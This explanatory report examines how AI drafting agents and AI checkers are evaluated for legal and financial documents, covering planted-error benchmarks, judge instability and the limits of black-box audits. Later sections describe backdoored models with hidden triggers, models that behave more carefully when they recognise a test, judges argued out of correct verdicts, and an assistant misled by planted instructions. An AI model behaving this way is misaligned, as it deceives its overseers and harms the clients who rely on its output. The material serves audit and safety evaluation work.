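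The invented old-certificate experiment, in which the certificate raises the share of wrong memos from 3% to 12%, could test this more directly. If the agent's average confidence in the ratio is 97% with and without the certificate, it is well calibrated on the clean bundles and overconfident by 9 points on the bundles with the certificate. The tester should also compare confidence in the 24 wrong memos with confidence in the 176 right ones. If it is clearly lower in the wrong memos, a lender could use it to decide which ratios to check first. If it is equally high in both, it won't help the lender catch errors caused by this kind of document.

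## How well people and AI checkers find the errors

An agent's own uncertainty doesn't help catch errors it makes confidently, so a checker has to find them. A checker is a person or program that looks for errors in a finished draft. Researchers also use checkers to measure the error rates they publish, and those rates can be far off if the checker misses errors or flags correct text as wrong.

Let *e* be the share of claims that are really wrong, *r* the share of wrong claims that the checker flags, and *f* the share of correct claims that it flags by mistake. The share of all claims that it flags is then

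flagged = *e* × *r* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose a checker catches 60% of wrong claims (*r*) and flags 3% of all claims. If it flags 1% of correct claims by mistake (*f*), the true error rate is about 3.4%. If *f* is 2.5%, the true rate is about 0.9%. Readers therefore need estimates of both *r* and *f* to interpret a published error rate.

### Planting errors in real briefs

Researchers can estimate how many errors a checker finds, and how often it flags something correct, by inserting known errors into real documents. Liu and colleagues tested AI citation checkers this way. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 briefs filed in US federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, early enough that AI is unlikely to have written them. They planted errors in 500 of the excerpts, for example by replacing a case name, changing a page number or swapping a word or two in a quotation. They also added 300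 descriptions of court holdings that language models had written for an earlier study, checked each one by hand, and found that only 42 were right.

The AI checkers could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of American court decisions, and take up to 30 steps per excerpt. In the main set-up, the agent kept a list of every citation, quotation and holding, and updated its verdict on each after every search. Liu and colleagues ran five models this way on 390 of the excerpts. They also tested Claude Code, which organises the work in its own way. The table shows four of the six systems.

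| Checker | Recall: planted errors found | Precision: flags that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search tools | 84.4% | 40.8% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5 without tools | 58.2% | 36.9% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search tools | 66.9% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with search tools | 65.0% | 28.9% | 40.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | 68.8% |

F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). The paper's abstract gives only recall and F1 for GPT-5, but a reader can recover the precision by rearranging the formula:

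*P* = F1 × *R* / (2*R* − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.408

For every 100 planted errors, GPT-5 missed 16 and raised about 207 flags, of which about 123 were false alarms. Claude Code missed more errors, 37, but raised only about 83 flags, about 20 of them false alarms.

A real brief would usually produce more false alarms per error, because it would have a smaller share of wrong citations than this dataset, where about a quarter contained an error. Suppose a brief has 100 citations and two are wrong. If each checker flags correct material about as often as it did in the test, GPT-5 would raise about 41 flags, and fewer than two would be right. Claude Code would raise seven or eight, and on average about one would be right. If a lawyer needs five minutes to resolve each flag, GPT-5's flags would take almost three and a half hours and Claude Code's about 40 minutes. Checking all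 100 citations by hand at that speed would take more than eight hours. Both checkers would save time, but a lawyer who relied on Claude Code would miss, on average, more than a third of the errors.

GPT-5 found 95.2% of the altered quotations, 83.2% of the misrepresented holdings and 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Most of the models found over 80% of the nonexistent cases, but this may overstate how well they would detect the more plausible citations that AI drafters can invent. Liu and colleagues built the fake citations from series of law reports that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", so a checker could reject them without looking anything up.

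GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, although the median excerpt cited only two cases. It reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of excerpts, sometimes because it kept repeating a search that had already failed. The longest brief Liu and colleagues collected has over 1,000 citations, so checking a complete document this way could be slow and expensive.

### Cases that a checker can't look up

Checkers raised some false alarms because they couldn't find a real case. The test excerpts included 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup did not recognise. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, while GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and often found the case elsewhere. Weaker models seem to have treated a gap in the database as evidence that the case did not exist.

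Limited access also makes page numbers harder to check, because the official page breaks for many decisions are available only in Westlaw and LexisNexis, which are paid services. About a fifth of the decisions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. A stronger model would still struggle with these, because it can't confirm that a passage is on page 514 if its copy doesn't show page numbers.

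Law firms can pay for a commercial database, but people who represent themselves often can't, and they are also less likely to spot a suspicious citation. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, with generally complete coverage of decisions since 2001. An AI checker's false alarm rate could therefore differ between the two countries even with the same model.

### False alarms on correct accounts

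In *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) planted errors in the financial statements of large American companies. The main test had 43 correct sets of statements and 62 with one altered figure each. Panda used the same prompt for all 14 model runs. It listed accounting relationships to check and asked whether the statements contained an error.

Nine of the 14 flagged at least 95% of the correct statements as wrong. Seven of those flagged every statement they checked, including runs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Only Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, classified all 105 statements correctly.

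In most of the false alarms that Panda examined, the arithmetic was correct. GPT-4.1 added Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, compared that with the $35.0 billion listed as total current assets, and reported an inconsistency. The simplified statements had left out the smaller assets that made up the difference. Of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, 39 involved a real difference with an innocent explanation like this one.

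The prompt probably contributed to the false alarms, since it listed simplified subtotals that a model could easily take as complete. Panda wrote another version of the prompt that warned models about missing line items, but did not compare the models on it, so we don't know how many false alarms better instructions would prevent.

F1 can hide this problem. A useless checker that flags everything finds all 62 errors with a precision of 59%, which gives it an F1 of 74.3%. That is higher than the 68.1% for Panda's ordinary program, which tested 15 fixed accounting rules and found about half the errors with no false alarms. Buyers comparing products should also ask for the false alarm rate on correct documents.

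Panda's method of planting errors also made some of them too easy to find. Raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, and the decimals stand out in accounts that otherwise use whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered figures, Claude Sonnet 4's recall fell from 100% to 79.0%, and it still raised no false alarms. Since there were only 43 correct statements, its actual rate of false alarms could be as high as about 8%.

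With 30 rules instead of 15, the ordinary program found every planted error but also flagged every correct set of statements, because some of the new rules failed whenever a line item was missing. Fixed rules seem most useful for relationships that must hold exactly, such as net income matching in the income statement and the cash flow statement.

### Inconsistencies in long documents

*On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* introduces FIND, a benchmark in which experts inserted inconsistencies by hand into long technical documents. GPT-5 found 64% of them. In later results from *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?*, by Kensho, the company behind the benchmark, GPT-5.5 found 76% on average. Its score was lowest on bond disclosures (60%), higher on quarterly company reports (84%), and highest on reports from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (92%).

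A consistent document can still be wrong. A memo that uses EBITDA from the wrong year throughout would pass a consistency check. But Kensho points out that consistency is necessary for a document to be correct, and that a checker can test for it even when it has nothing else to verify a company's claims against.

*PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can detect false answers to questions about long financial documents. Ji and colleagues started with questions, excerpts, and true and false answers that human annotators had validated. They then varied the amount of surrounding text and the position of the relevant passage, so that a tester can see whether a checker misses an error because it can't understand the passage or because it can't find it. They report that models without special training had severe difficulty with long documents, and that training on the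 dataset was a promising remedy.

AI checkers also need to explain the errors they find. In *AuditBench*, a test on financial statements, models had trouble explaining the errors they detected and citing the relevant accounting standards. A reviewer who gets a correct flag with a bad explanation may dismiss it as a false alarm or have to redo the analysis to see what is wrong.

### How far to trust an AI judge

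Many of the studies described so far use AI judges to score long documents, because experts are slow and expensive. *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared a panel of three AI judges with a panel of three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience. Both panels answered yes-or-no questions about financial reports, such as whether a report covered a particular topic. The two panels agreed on 98.67% of the items on which each panel was unanimous, but those were only 2,867 of the 4,052 items.

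The two panels' majority verdicts agreed on 90.42% of all items. On the 1,185 items where at least one panel was divided, they agreed only about 70% of the time, which isn't much better than the 50% that coin flips would produce on a yes-or-no question.

Two human experts gave the same answer 81.1% of the time on average, while an AI judge and an expert agreed 84.8% of the time. An AI judge therefore seems a reasonable substitute for an additional analyst on this task. But the questions covered comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability, so the results don't show that AI judges can catch a wrong revenue figure.

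*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, tested whether AI judges give consistent verdicts. Nine models judged questions such as whether a reply was unsafe or whether AI had written a text. Repeating the question or making trivial changes altered 2–9% of verdicts. Luan and colleagues also found that 9.01% of judgments changed at least once in three identical runs.

Pushback had a much larger effect. The researchers challenged each verdict over ten turns with scripted messages that expressed doubt, gave a counterargument, appealed to an expert or falsely claimed that three reviewers disagreed. Depending on the model, 25–71% of verdicts changed. When another AI model adapted its arguments to the judge's replies, 62–91% changed. On tasks with known answers, most changes were from right to wrong.

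These rates are probably higher than they would be for checking a memo, because the researchers selected items on which judges were likely to be uncertain. None of the tasks involved law or finance. The results are consistent with the high agreement with analysts, since nobody argued with the judges in that study. They matter for systems in which a drafting agent can reply to the checker's objections, because the checker may withdraw a correct flag if the drafter insists, for example, that its debt ratio is right. It would be safer to record the checker's first verdict and send any dispute to a person.

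A judge model that gives the same answer every time may still change it readily when challenged. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most stable of nine models under trivial changes, which altered 2% of its verdicts, but sustained pressure altered 44%. The best easily computed predictor of which verdicts would change was how strongly the nine models agreed at the start. A reviewer could use this level of agreement to decide which items need human attention, although unanimous judges can still be wrong.

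### Errors shared by drafter and checker

A checking model is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the drafting model. If a drafter gets 2% of claims wrong and a checker catches 80% of those, 0.4% of claims will be wrong and unflagged. This estimate is valid only if the 80% was measured on that drafter's own errors, because a checker that catches 80% of planted errors may do much worse on errors that come from a misunderstanding it shares with the drafter.

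In Demir's missing-holding experiment, requiring pplx-decider to agree with Gemini cut wrong citations only from 18.4% to 9.4% of items, so when Gemini was wrong, pplx-decider chose the same holding about half the time (9.4 / 18.4 = 51%). Each question had six options, five of them wrong. If pplx-decider had been wrong every time Gemini was, and had spread its choices evenly across the five wrong options, it would have matched Gemini's choice only 20% of the time, so the two models evidently tended to choose the same wrong answers.

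The question that all six language models got wrong was about whether a court should introduce a remedy at a late stage. They picked a holding with similar wording about when someone had sought a remedy, while three of the four decision models correctly answered that none of the holdings fit. A different kind of checker may therefore help more than another chatbot, but even pplx-decider, a decision model, repeated half of Gemini's errors.

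Adding more checkers won't help if they all misread the document in the same way. In Panda's test, a majority vote of the 14 runs would have wrongly flagged at least 41 of the 43 correct statements, even though the runs came from several competing developers.

Checkers can also rely on the same sources as the drafter. If a bad scan turns 120 into 129 and both models read the scan, the checker will confirm the error. A better check would start from the original file or recalculate the figure from other parts of the accounts. The checker also should not see the drafter's explanation until it has reached its own answer, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to the same mistake.

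### Human reviewers

People miss errors in documents written without AI. When GPT-5 flagged apparently correct citations, Liu and colleagues checked the originals and found more than ten mistakes by the lawyers, such as "Fuentes v. Shervin" for *Fuentes v. Shevin*. In FIND, GPT-5 suggested 196 inconsistencies in 50 research papers, and the researchers judged 136 to be real errors that the papers' authors had missed. A planted-error study that treats the original documents as error-free will therefore count some correct flags as false alarms.

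Reviewing an AI draft can also take a long time. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes this work for depositions, which are transcripts of sworn testimony given before trial. To verify a summary properly, a lawyer has to compare it with the whole transcript, because the cited passages alone would not show what the summary left out. The paper's nine example transcripts average about 3,760 lines.

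Farzi and colleagues built a prototype that extracts a list of facts from the transcript, each with its page and line, and marks which facts the summary covers. It also checks the summary's citations. In one example, a summary listed a life insurance policy as worth $10 million. The cited passage gave the amount but did not mention life insurance, so the prototype marked the citation as insufficient.

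The prototype's list of facts should make omissions easier to spot, but a language model writes that list too. If the model overlooks an important admission by a witness, the lawyer will see no gap in the summary. The prototype also uses one Claude model to write summaries and another to evaluate them, which may make shared errors more likely. Farzi and colleagues did not test whether lawyers found more errors with the prototype.

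In an earlier study, highlighting the source text increased legal experts' trust in AI summaries and reduced their editing time. This is an improvement only if the experts still caught the errors. Someone who trusts a summary more will probably edit it faster whether or not it is right. Measuring trust and editing time therefore can't distinguish efficient work from over-reliance, which means relying on an AI system without checking it enough.

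None of these studies measured how many errors lawyers, analysts or auditors catch in AI drafts. A tester could measure this by giving reviewers the same memo with ten planted errors. Half of the reviewers would work alone, and half would also get an AI checker's report that flags six of the errors. The second group would probably find more of those six, but comparing how many of the other four each group finds would reveal more. If the group with the report finds fewer, its reviewers are treating the lack of a flag as a sign that a claim is correct. The tester should also record how long each reviewer takes, because one who finishes in half the time may have skipped the unflagged claims.

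Reviewers who see many false alarms could also start dismissing correct flags. This is a real danger with a checker like GPT-5, which was wrong in about three of every five flags. The tester could vary the number of false alarms to see when reviewers stop investigating flags.

### What the rules ask of the reviewer

Courts and bar authorities are starting to state the reviewer's duties more explicitly. Demir reports that California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address invented output. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Under a Texas proposal, anyone who signs a filing would represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

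The people who file the documents have these duties, and running an AI checker that misses errors isn't enough to fulfill them. They also have to read the decisions they cite, which they may be unable to get without a paid subscription.

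## What black-box evaluation cannot establish

Even a perfect checker can judge only the drafts it receives. If a vendor shows a law firm hundreds of correct memos, the firm still has to decide whether the agent will get future memos right, including those that rely on documents from an opponent.

### What a clean record implies

Suppose an agent writes *n* drafts from independently chosen source bundles and none contains an error. If the true share of drafts with errors is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/*n*. So an agent that writes 300 drafts without an error could still have an error rate of about 1%.

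The bound assumes the checker catches every bad draft. If it catches only 60% of them, the bound for 300 drafts rises to about 1.7%. The number of bundles also matters. If the 300 drafts come from 30 bundles, each run ten times, almost 10% of all bundles could still cause an error every time.

Random testing can easily miss a rare condition that makes an agent fail. If 1 in 1,000 test inputs contains the condition, 500 random tests will miss it 61% of the time (0.999⁵⁰⁰). Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates that a tester needs 2,996 random inputs for a 95% chance of encountering such a condition and 4,606 for a 99% chance. The agent may also fail on only some of the inputs that contain the condition. If it fails on 12% of them, a tester needs about 25,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

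All of these figures hold only if inputs arrive at random, but an opponent chooses them. A seller who has found the one kind of contract in 1,000 that makes the buyer's agent fail will send that kind. The buyer's memo will then almost certainly be wrong, even if the agent's average failure rate is 0.1%.

What a clean record shows also depends on what the auditor presumed beforehand. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor keeps a starting presumption unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it. Suppose the standard is an error rate of at most 1%. If the auditor presumes that the agent meets it, ten clean drafts leave that presumption in place, and the vendor has little reason to provide more. If the auditor presumes that the agent fails it, the vendor needs about 300 clean drafts to reject that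 presumption.

Cen and Alur also warn that repeated audits weaken statistical guarantees. An agent with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of writing 300 drafts without an error. If a vendor separately tests ten versions with that error rate, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass all 300. A buyer should therefore ask how many versions the vendor tested.

### The 2026 theorems

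Srivastava asks how wrong an estimate of risk can be when a model behaves differently in use than in testing. In this setting, the model has an internal switch that certain inputs, called triggers, turn on. The model's outputs exactly match those of a safe model while the switch is off and always differ from them while it is on.

In the loan example, an agent might get the covenant wrong whenever the bundle contains an old certificate and right in every other case. Old certificates might be rare in the test set but common in the lender's files.

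| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ε | Share of test inputs that contain the trigger | 0.001 |
| δ | Share of inputs in real use that contain it | 0.25 |
| *L* | Difference in average loss between inputs with and without the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| *m* | Number of tests | 500 |

A passive tester draws inputs at random from the test set. Srivastava compares a safe model with one that has the trigger, and proves that any method of estimating risk from the test results will have, for at least one of the two, an average error of at least

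(δ*L* / 4) × (1 − ε)^*m*

There is a 61% chance that the 500 tests contain no old certificate. When they contain none, the two agents give identical results, even though one has an error rate of 0% in use and the other 25%. A tester's single estimate can then do no better than the midpoint, 12.5%, which is off by 12.5 percentage points for both agents. Because Srivastava's proof takes some cautious steps, the minimum error it guarantees is smaller, at 3.8 points. With 3,000 tests, that minimum falls to 0.3 points because the tests will probably include an old certificate.

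An adaptive tester uses adversarial probing and can choose any input. For this case, Srivastava scatters the triggers with a random function, so that every new input has the same chance ε of being one, however cleverly the tester chooses it. The chance that *m* tests hit a trigger is then at most *m*ε, and the minimum average error is

(ε*L* / 4) × (1 − *m*ε)

This bound is very weak when the trigger is rare. In the example it is about 0.01 percentage points, and it reaches zero at 1,000 tests. The bound depends on ε instead of δ because triggers scattered at random are, on average, as rare in use as in testing. Someone who ran no tests and always estimated the risk as zero would be off by only 0.1 percentage points on average. Srivastava acknowledges that this construction can't produce a trigger that is rare in testing but common in use, so the adaptive theorem doesn't show that a tester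 who searches will miss a failure that is common in use. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that "no black-box evaluator" can reliably estimate the risk when testers expect to meet few triggers.

Srivastava's computational result does produce that gap, using a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. For example, each contract might carry two long reference numbers, with the agent misbehaving only if the function turns the second number into the first. A tester who tries random pairs will practically never find a match, but an opponent with the key can work out a matching second number for any first number, so every contract the opponent sends can be a trigger. No tester with a realistic amount of computing power could tell this agent from a safe one by its outputs.

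This result depends on mathematical assumptions that are widely accepted but unproven. It also requires that the tester cannot run the function forwards, because anyone who could would pick a second number, compute the first and have a working trigger. Since somebody must also have built the check into the model, the theorem applies to sabotage, perhaps by a supplier who tampered with a model before a vendor bought it. It has little bearing on an agent that copies old ratios by accident.

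### The white-box contrast

Srivastava then gives the tester a probe, a program that reads the model's internal activity and reports whether the switch is on. Let α₁ be the share of triggers that the probe detects, α₀ the share of other inputs that it correctly clears, and γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1 its overall quality. If the probe flags a share *q* of inputs, the true share of triggers is

(*q* − (1 − α₀)) / γ

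This is the same correction that turns a checker's flags into an error rate. To estimate the risk to within *t*, with a chance of at most η of a larger error, Srivastava says it is enough to collect

*m* ≥ (18 / (γ²*t*²)) × ln(12 / η)

inputs from real use and as many from testing. The number doesn't depend on how rare the trigger is, which is the advantage over black-box testing.

The probe's practical advantage is smaller than it seems. With γ = 0.8, a tolerance of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, the formula gives a sample size of about 62,000 inputs of each kind. A lender that can collect inputs from real use could instead check about 740 of the resulting memos directly and get the same precision without any access to the model. The tester also has to know how accurate the probe is, which normally requires examples of the trigger, and these aren't available for a failure nobody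 has discovered yet.

The published proof also has an error. Srivastava's formulas for correcting the measured losses leave out how common the trigger is, so they usually give the wrong answer. Suppose a probe is right 90% of the time on inputs with and without the trigger, and the model fails on every input with the trigger and no others. If 10% of inputs have the trigger, the true risk is 10%, but the formulas give about 1.2% however many inputs the tester collects. Correct formulas exist, and a good probe would still help, but testers shouldn't rely on the stated sample size.

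### How well the assumptions fit drafting agents

Srivastava builds worst-case models and says the bounds don't imply that ordinary trained models behave like them. For drafting agents, the least realistic assumption seems to be that the model looks perfectly safe until it meets the exact trigger. An agent that copies a ratio from last quarter's certificate will probably also make mistakes with a certificate from two quarters ago or a ratio in an old email. A tester who finds one of these mistakes can work towards the others by changing one detail at a time. This wouldn't work on the scattered triggers in the worst-case models, so adaptive testing is likely to achieve more on real agents than the theorem suggests.

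The other main assumption, that a trigger is rare in testing but common in use, is quite realistic. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contains little snow but whose owner lives somewhere snowy. The remedy is to test in the snow. Similarly, a lender whose files often contain old certificates could draw its test bundles from those files. Then ε would equal δ, and even 20 bundles would almost certainly include a certificate. Black-box testing often fails because testers choose the wrong inputs, and access to the model's weights is not the obvious fix for that.

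### Whether auditors need more than black-box access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for more access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They point out that there are far too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee that a system is safe. Auditors also can't study the parts of a system separately, such as a filter that blocks some of the model's outputs. A developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

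Black-box access also limits how well an auditor can explain an agent's output. The auditor can ask the agent why it wrote 3.5, but Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models' accounts of their own decisions tend not to match the process that produced those decisions. An answer such as "I calculated the ratio from the current accounts" therefore needs checking like any other generated statement.

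Auditors who have a model's weights can search for failures more efficiently by using gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output. They can also fine-tune the model to look for hidden abilities, or examine what information it represents internally. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who suspects that a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether the user was liberal or conservative, the auditor would have stronger evidence against that suspicion than any set of sample answers could provide.

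That test would rarely work for a drafting agent. The agent has to register that the partner believes the borrower is in breach, or it couldn't respond to the comment. Finding a representation of the partner's belief inside the model therefore doesn't show whether that belief changes the ratio in the memo. Casper and colleagues also accept that methods for interpreting models are imperfect, and that some black-box attacks on language models, including ones written by people, are competitive with white-box ones.

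Cen and Alur argue that evaluators need at least black-box access. Many different finished models can fit the same training data, training methods or structural description, so none of these is enough to establish how a particular model behaves. Testing the finished model produces evidence about that model, which they compare to crash-testing a car without taking it apart. Black-box tests are also cheaper, protect trade secrets, and still work after the developer changes the model's design.

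Cen and Alur agree that black-box access is not always sufficient, so the two positions are closer than they seem. An auditor can't use it to learn what the developers intended, for example, or whether they followed good practice. How much more access an auditor needs depends on the question. Running an agent on a particular bundle is enough to establish that it misreports the debt ratio there, but not that it has no hidden trigger.

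They do seem to disagree about how representative test results are. Cen and Alur write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong for a drafting agent, whose vendor can replace the model after the test and whose output can vary between runs. Their suggested future work includes ensuring that audit evidence reflects the deployed system's behaviour, which would be unnecessary if the guarantee always held.

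### An experiment in white-box auditing

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) compares black-box and white-box tests. In one of its four tasks, language models rated 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. In the usual black-box test, evaluators change the gender stated in an applicant's profile and compare the ratings.

For the white-box test, Cyberey and colleagues found a direction in the model's internal activity that separates texts the model associates with women from texts it associates with men. They then used a method called activation steering: they gave the model profiles that did not state a gender, removed that direction from its activity, and added it back at 11 strengths. If the rating changes with the strength, the model's decision is sensitive to gender.

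A better black-box test replaced the stated gender with first names. The table gives the difference in the predicted probability of bad credit, in percentage points. A negative number means the model rated women as safer borrowers than men. The steering columns use directions from two text collections.

| Model | Gender stated | Names given almost only to girls or boys | Steering, collection 1 | Steering, collection 2 |
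|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 | −4.82 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 | −0.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 | −1.78 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 | −2.15 |

For Llama, the ordinary black-box test found almost no bias, while steering found much more. Testing with names then found most of the same bias without access to the model's internals. Cyberey and colleagues take this as confirmation that steering detects a real risk, but it is also evidence that the first black-box test was poorly designed. For Qwen, all the methods gave similar results.

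The sizes aren't strictly comparable, because a steering score is the change in the rating per unit of steering strength, while the other scores are differences between two groups of applicants. Steering scores can also depend heavily on how the tester found the steering direction. In a simulated criminal trial, Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, had a racial sensitivity score for convictions of 19.7 points with one direction and 4.6 with another. Both scores indicated more convictions for Black defendants. The black-box results had opposite signs, with a difference of 2.9 points against speakers of African American Language and 14.7 points in favour of speakers described as Black.

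Cyberey and colleagues treat this disagreement as a sign that black-box tests are unreliable. But the model may respond differently to a stated race than to a dialect, in which case both results describe its behaviour accurately.

A tester could adapt the method to sycophancy by looking for a direction that represents the partner's belief in a breach and checking whether steering along it changes the reported ratio. Nobody in this study tried anything similar on a long document. All the tested models were open and small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the method assumes that a concept corresponds to a single direction, which isn't true of every concept. Most law firms use commercial models whose weights they can't inspect. For them, the useful lesson is probably to try another kind of edit when the first shows no effect.

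### What a drafting agent hides

Most commercial drafting agents consist of several components. If such an agent wrote a false "not disclosed" like the one in the Home Depot memo, a user who saw only the memo couldn't tell whether the search had missed the earnings release, the conversion software had dropped the table, the model had overlooked the figure, or a later edit had removed it, and each cause needs a different repair.

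A tester can paste the missing passage into the instruction. If the error disappears, the search may have failed to return the passage. But pasting also makes the passage much more prominent, so the model may instead have overlooked it before.

Unannounced updates limit what earlier tests can establish. If the vendor replaces the model in April, 300 error-free drafts from March set no bound on the new model's error rate. An update can also spoil a comparison. Suppose a tester runs all the clean bundles on Monday and all the bundles with an old certificate on Thursday. If the vendor changed the model on Wednesday, the tester may blame the certificates for errors that the update caused. Alternating between the two kinds of bundle would protect the comparison, and rerunning a small fixed set every day might reveal the change, but neither would make the March results valid for April.

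Some products also choose between several models for each request without telling the user. This and the randomness in how models generate text make individual results hard to reproduce. If an agent fails on a bundle in 10% of runs, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem, and a tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. So if a law firm can't reproduce an error that a client reported in a memo, it hasn't shown that the client is mistaken.

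Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave more carefully. Srivastava cites research finding that models can tell evaluation from ordinary use. Invented companies may look like a test because of their tidy accounts and unfamiliar names. Reviewers can mix test bundles into the agent's normal work, in the same format as genuine files, or, with permission, run closed client files for which the firm already knows the right answers. If the agent makes more errors on the closed files than on equally difficult invented bundles, test recognition is one possible explanation. If the error rates are equal, the model might still have treated both sets as tests.

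### What logs and fixed versions would settle

Reviewers can get a lot of useful evidence from access that goes beyond black-box but excludes the model's weights, although the terms for this access are inconsistent. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) uses "grey-box" for limited access to the model's internals, such as its token probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses it for access to the logs, prompts, retrieved documents and records of tool use, but not the weights or training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes logs as "outside-the-box" access. A contract that promises a law firm "grey-box access" should therefore list what the firm will receive.

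Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the value of logs with an invented incident. A financial advice firm uses an assistant built on another company's model, and over several weeks it starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted document among those the assistant searches, a planted instruction, a model update or a weakness in the controls on its tools. A regulator who sees only the outputs can compare these explanations but can't say much with confidence. The firm can read the retrieved documents and rerun the parts it controls, which may be enough to find a corrupted document or a planted instruction, but only the model's provider can check the training data.

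With the same kind of record, a tester could answer most of the questions about the Home Depot error. If the earnings release never appears among the retrieved passages, the search failed. If the passage with the 0.8% figure reached the model, the search worked and the mistake came later. If the model's first draft contains the figure but the delivered memo doesn't, the tester should look at the revision step or an output filter.

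| Question about a faulty memo | Inputs and outputs only | With logs, saved passages and a fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Did the relevant page reach the model? | Usually unknown | The saved passages answer it |
| Did a filter or later edit cause the error? | Usually unknown | The first draft and the delivered memo can be compared |
| Did the model change between two tests? | A sudden change in results suggests it | Version records answer it, if they are accurate |
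| Did the old certificate cause the wrong ratio? | Editing the certificate gives good evidence | Editing it with every other passage held fixed gives better evidence |
| Did the model recognise a test? | Equal error rates don't rule it out | Logged reasoning may mention it, but might not |
| Is there a deliberately hidden trigger? | Can't be ruled out | Can't be ruled out |

A tester can tell from a log that a passage reached the model, but not whether the model used it. A memo might give a ratio of 3.5 because the agent copied it from the old certificate, or because an arithmetic mistake happened to produce the same number. To distinguish these, the tester still needs to run controlled tests, such as changing the figure in the certificate and checking whether the memo changes. Reusing the saved passages makes the results easier to interpret, because editing the certificate might otherwise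 also change which other documents the search returns.

A fixed version of an agent has to include more than the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend also saving the search store and the configuration, because both can change while the weights stay the same. They note that systems rarely save the context window, the full text given to the model when it writes. For a drafting agent, this may be the most useful record, since it contains the instruction, the retrieved passages and any earlier drafts as the model received them.

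Charnock and colleagues, who write about testing new models for dangerous abilities, make a related case for stable access, because outside researchers can't repeat a test if the developer has withdrawn the version they used. They also report that two outside evaluators had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. A law firm reviewing a product has an easier task, but a one-week trial would still be too short to see how the agent changes over several updates.

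The vendor usually produces these records, and outsiders have no established way to confirm which version of a model wrote a given memo. The logs would also contain confidential client documents, so a firm would need to control who reads them and how long the vendor keeps them. But a firm can ask for the records when it buys the product, and the vendor can provide them without sharing the model's weights.
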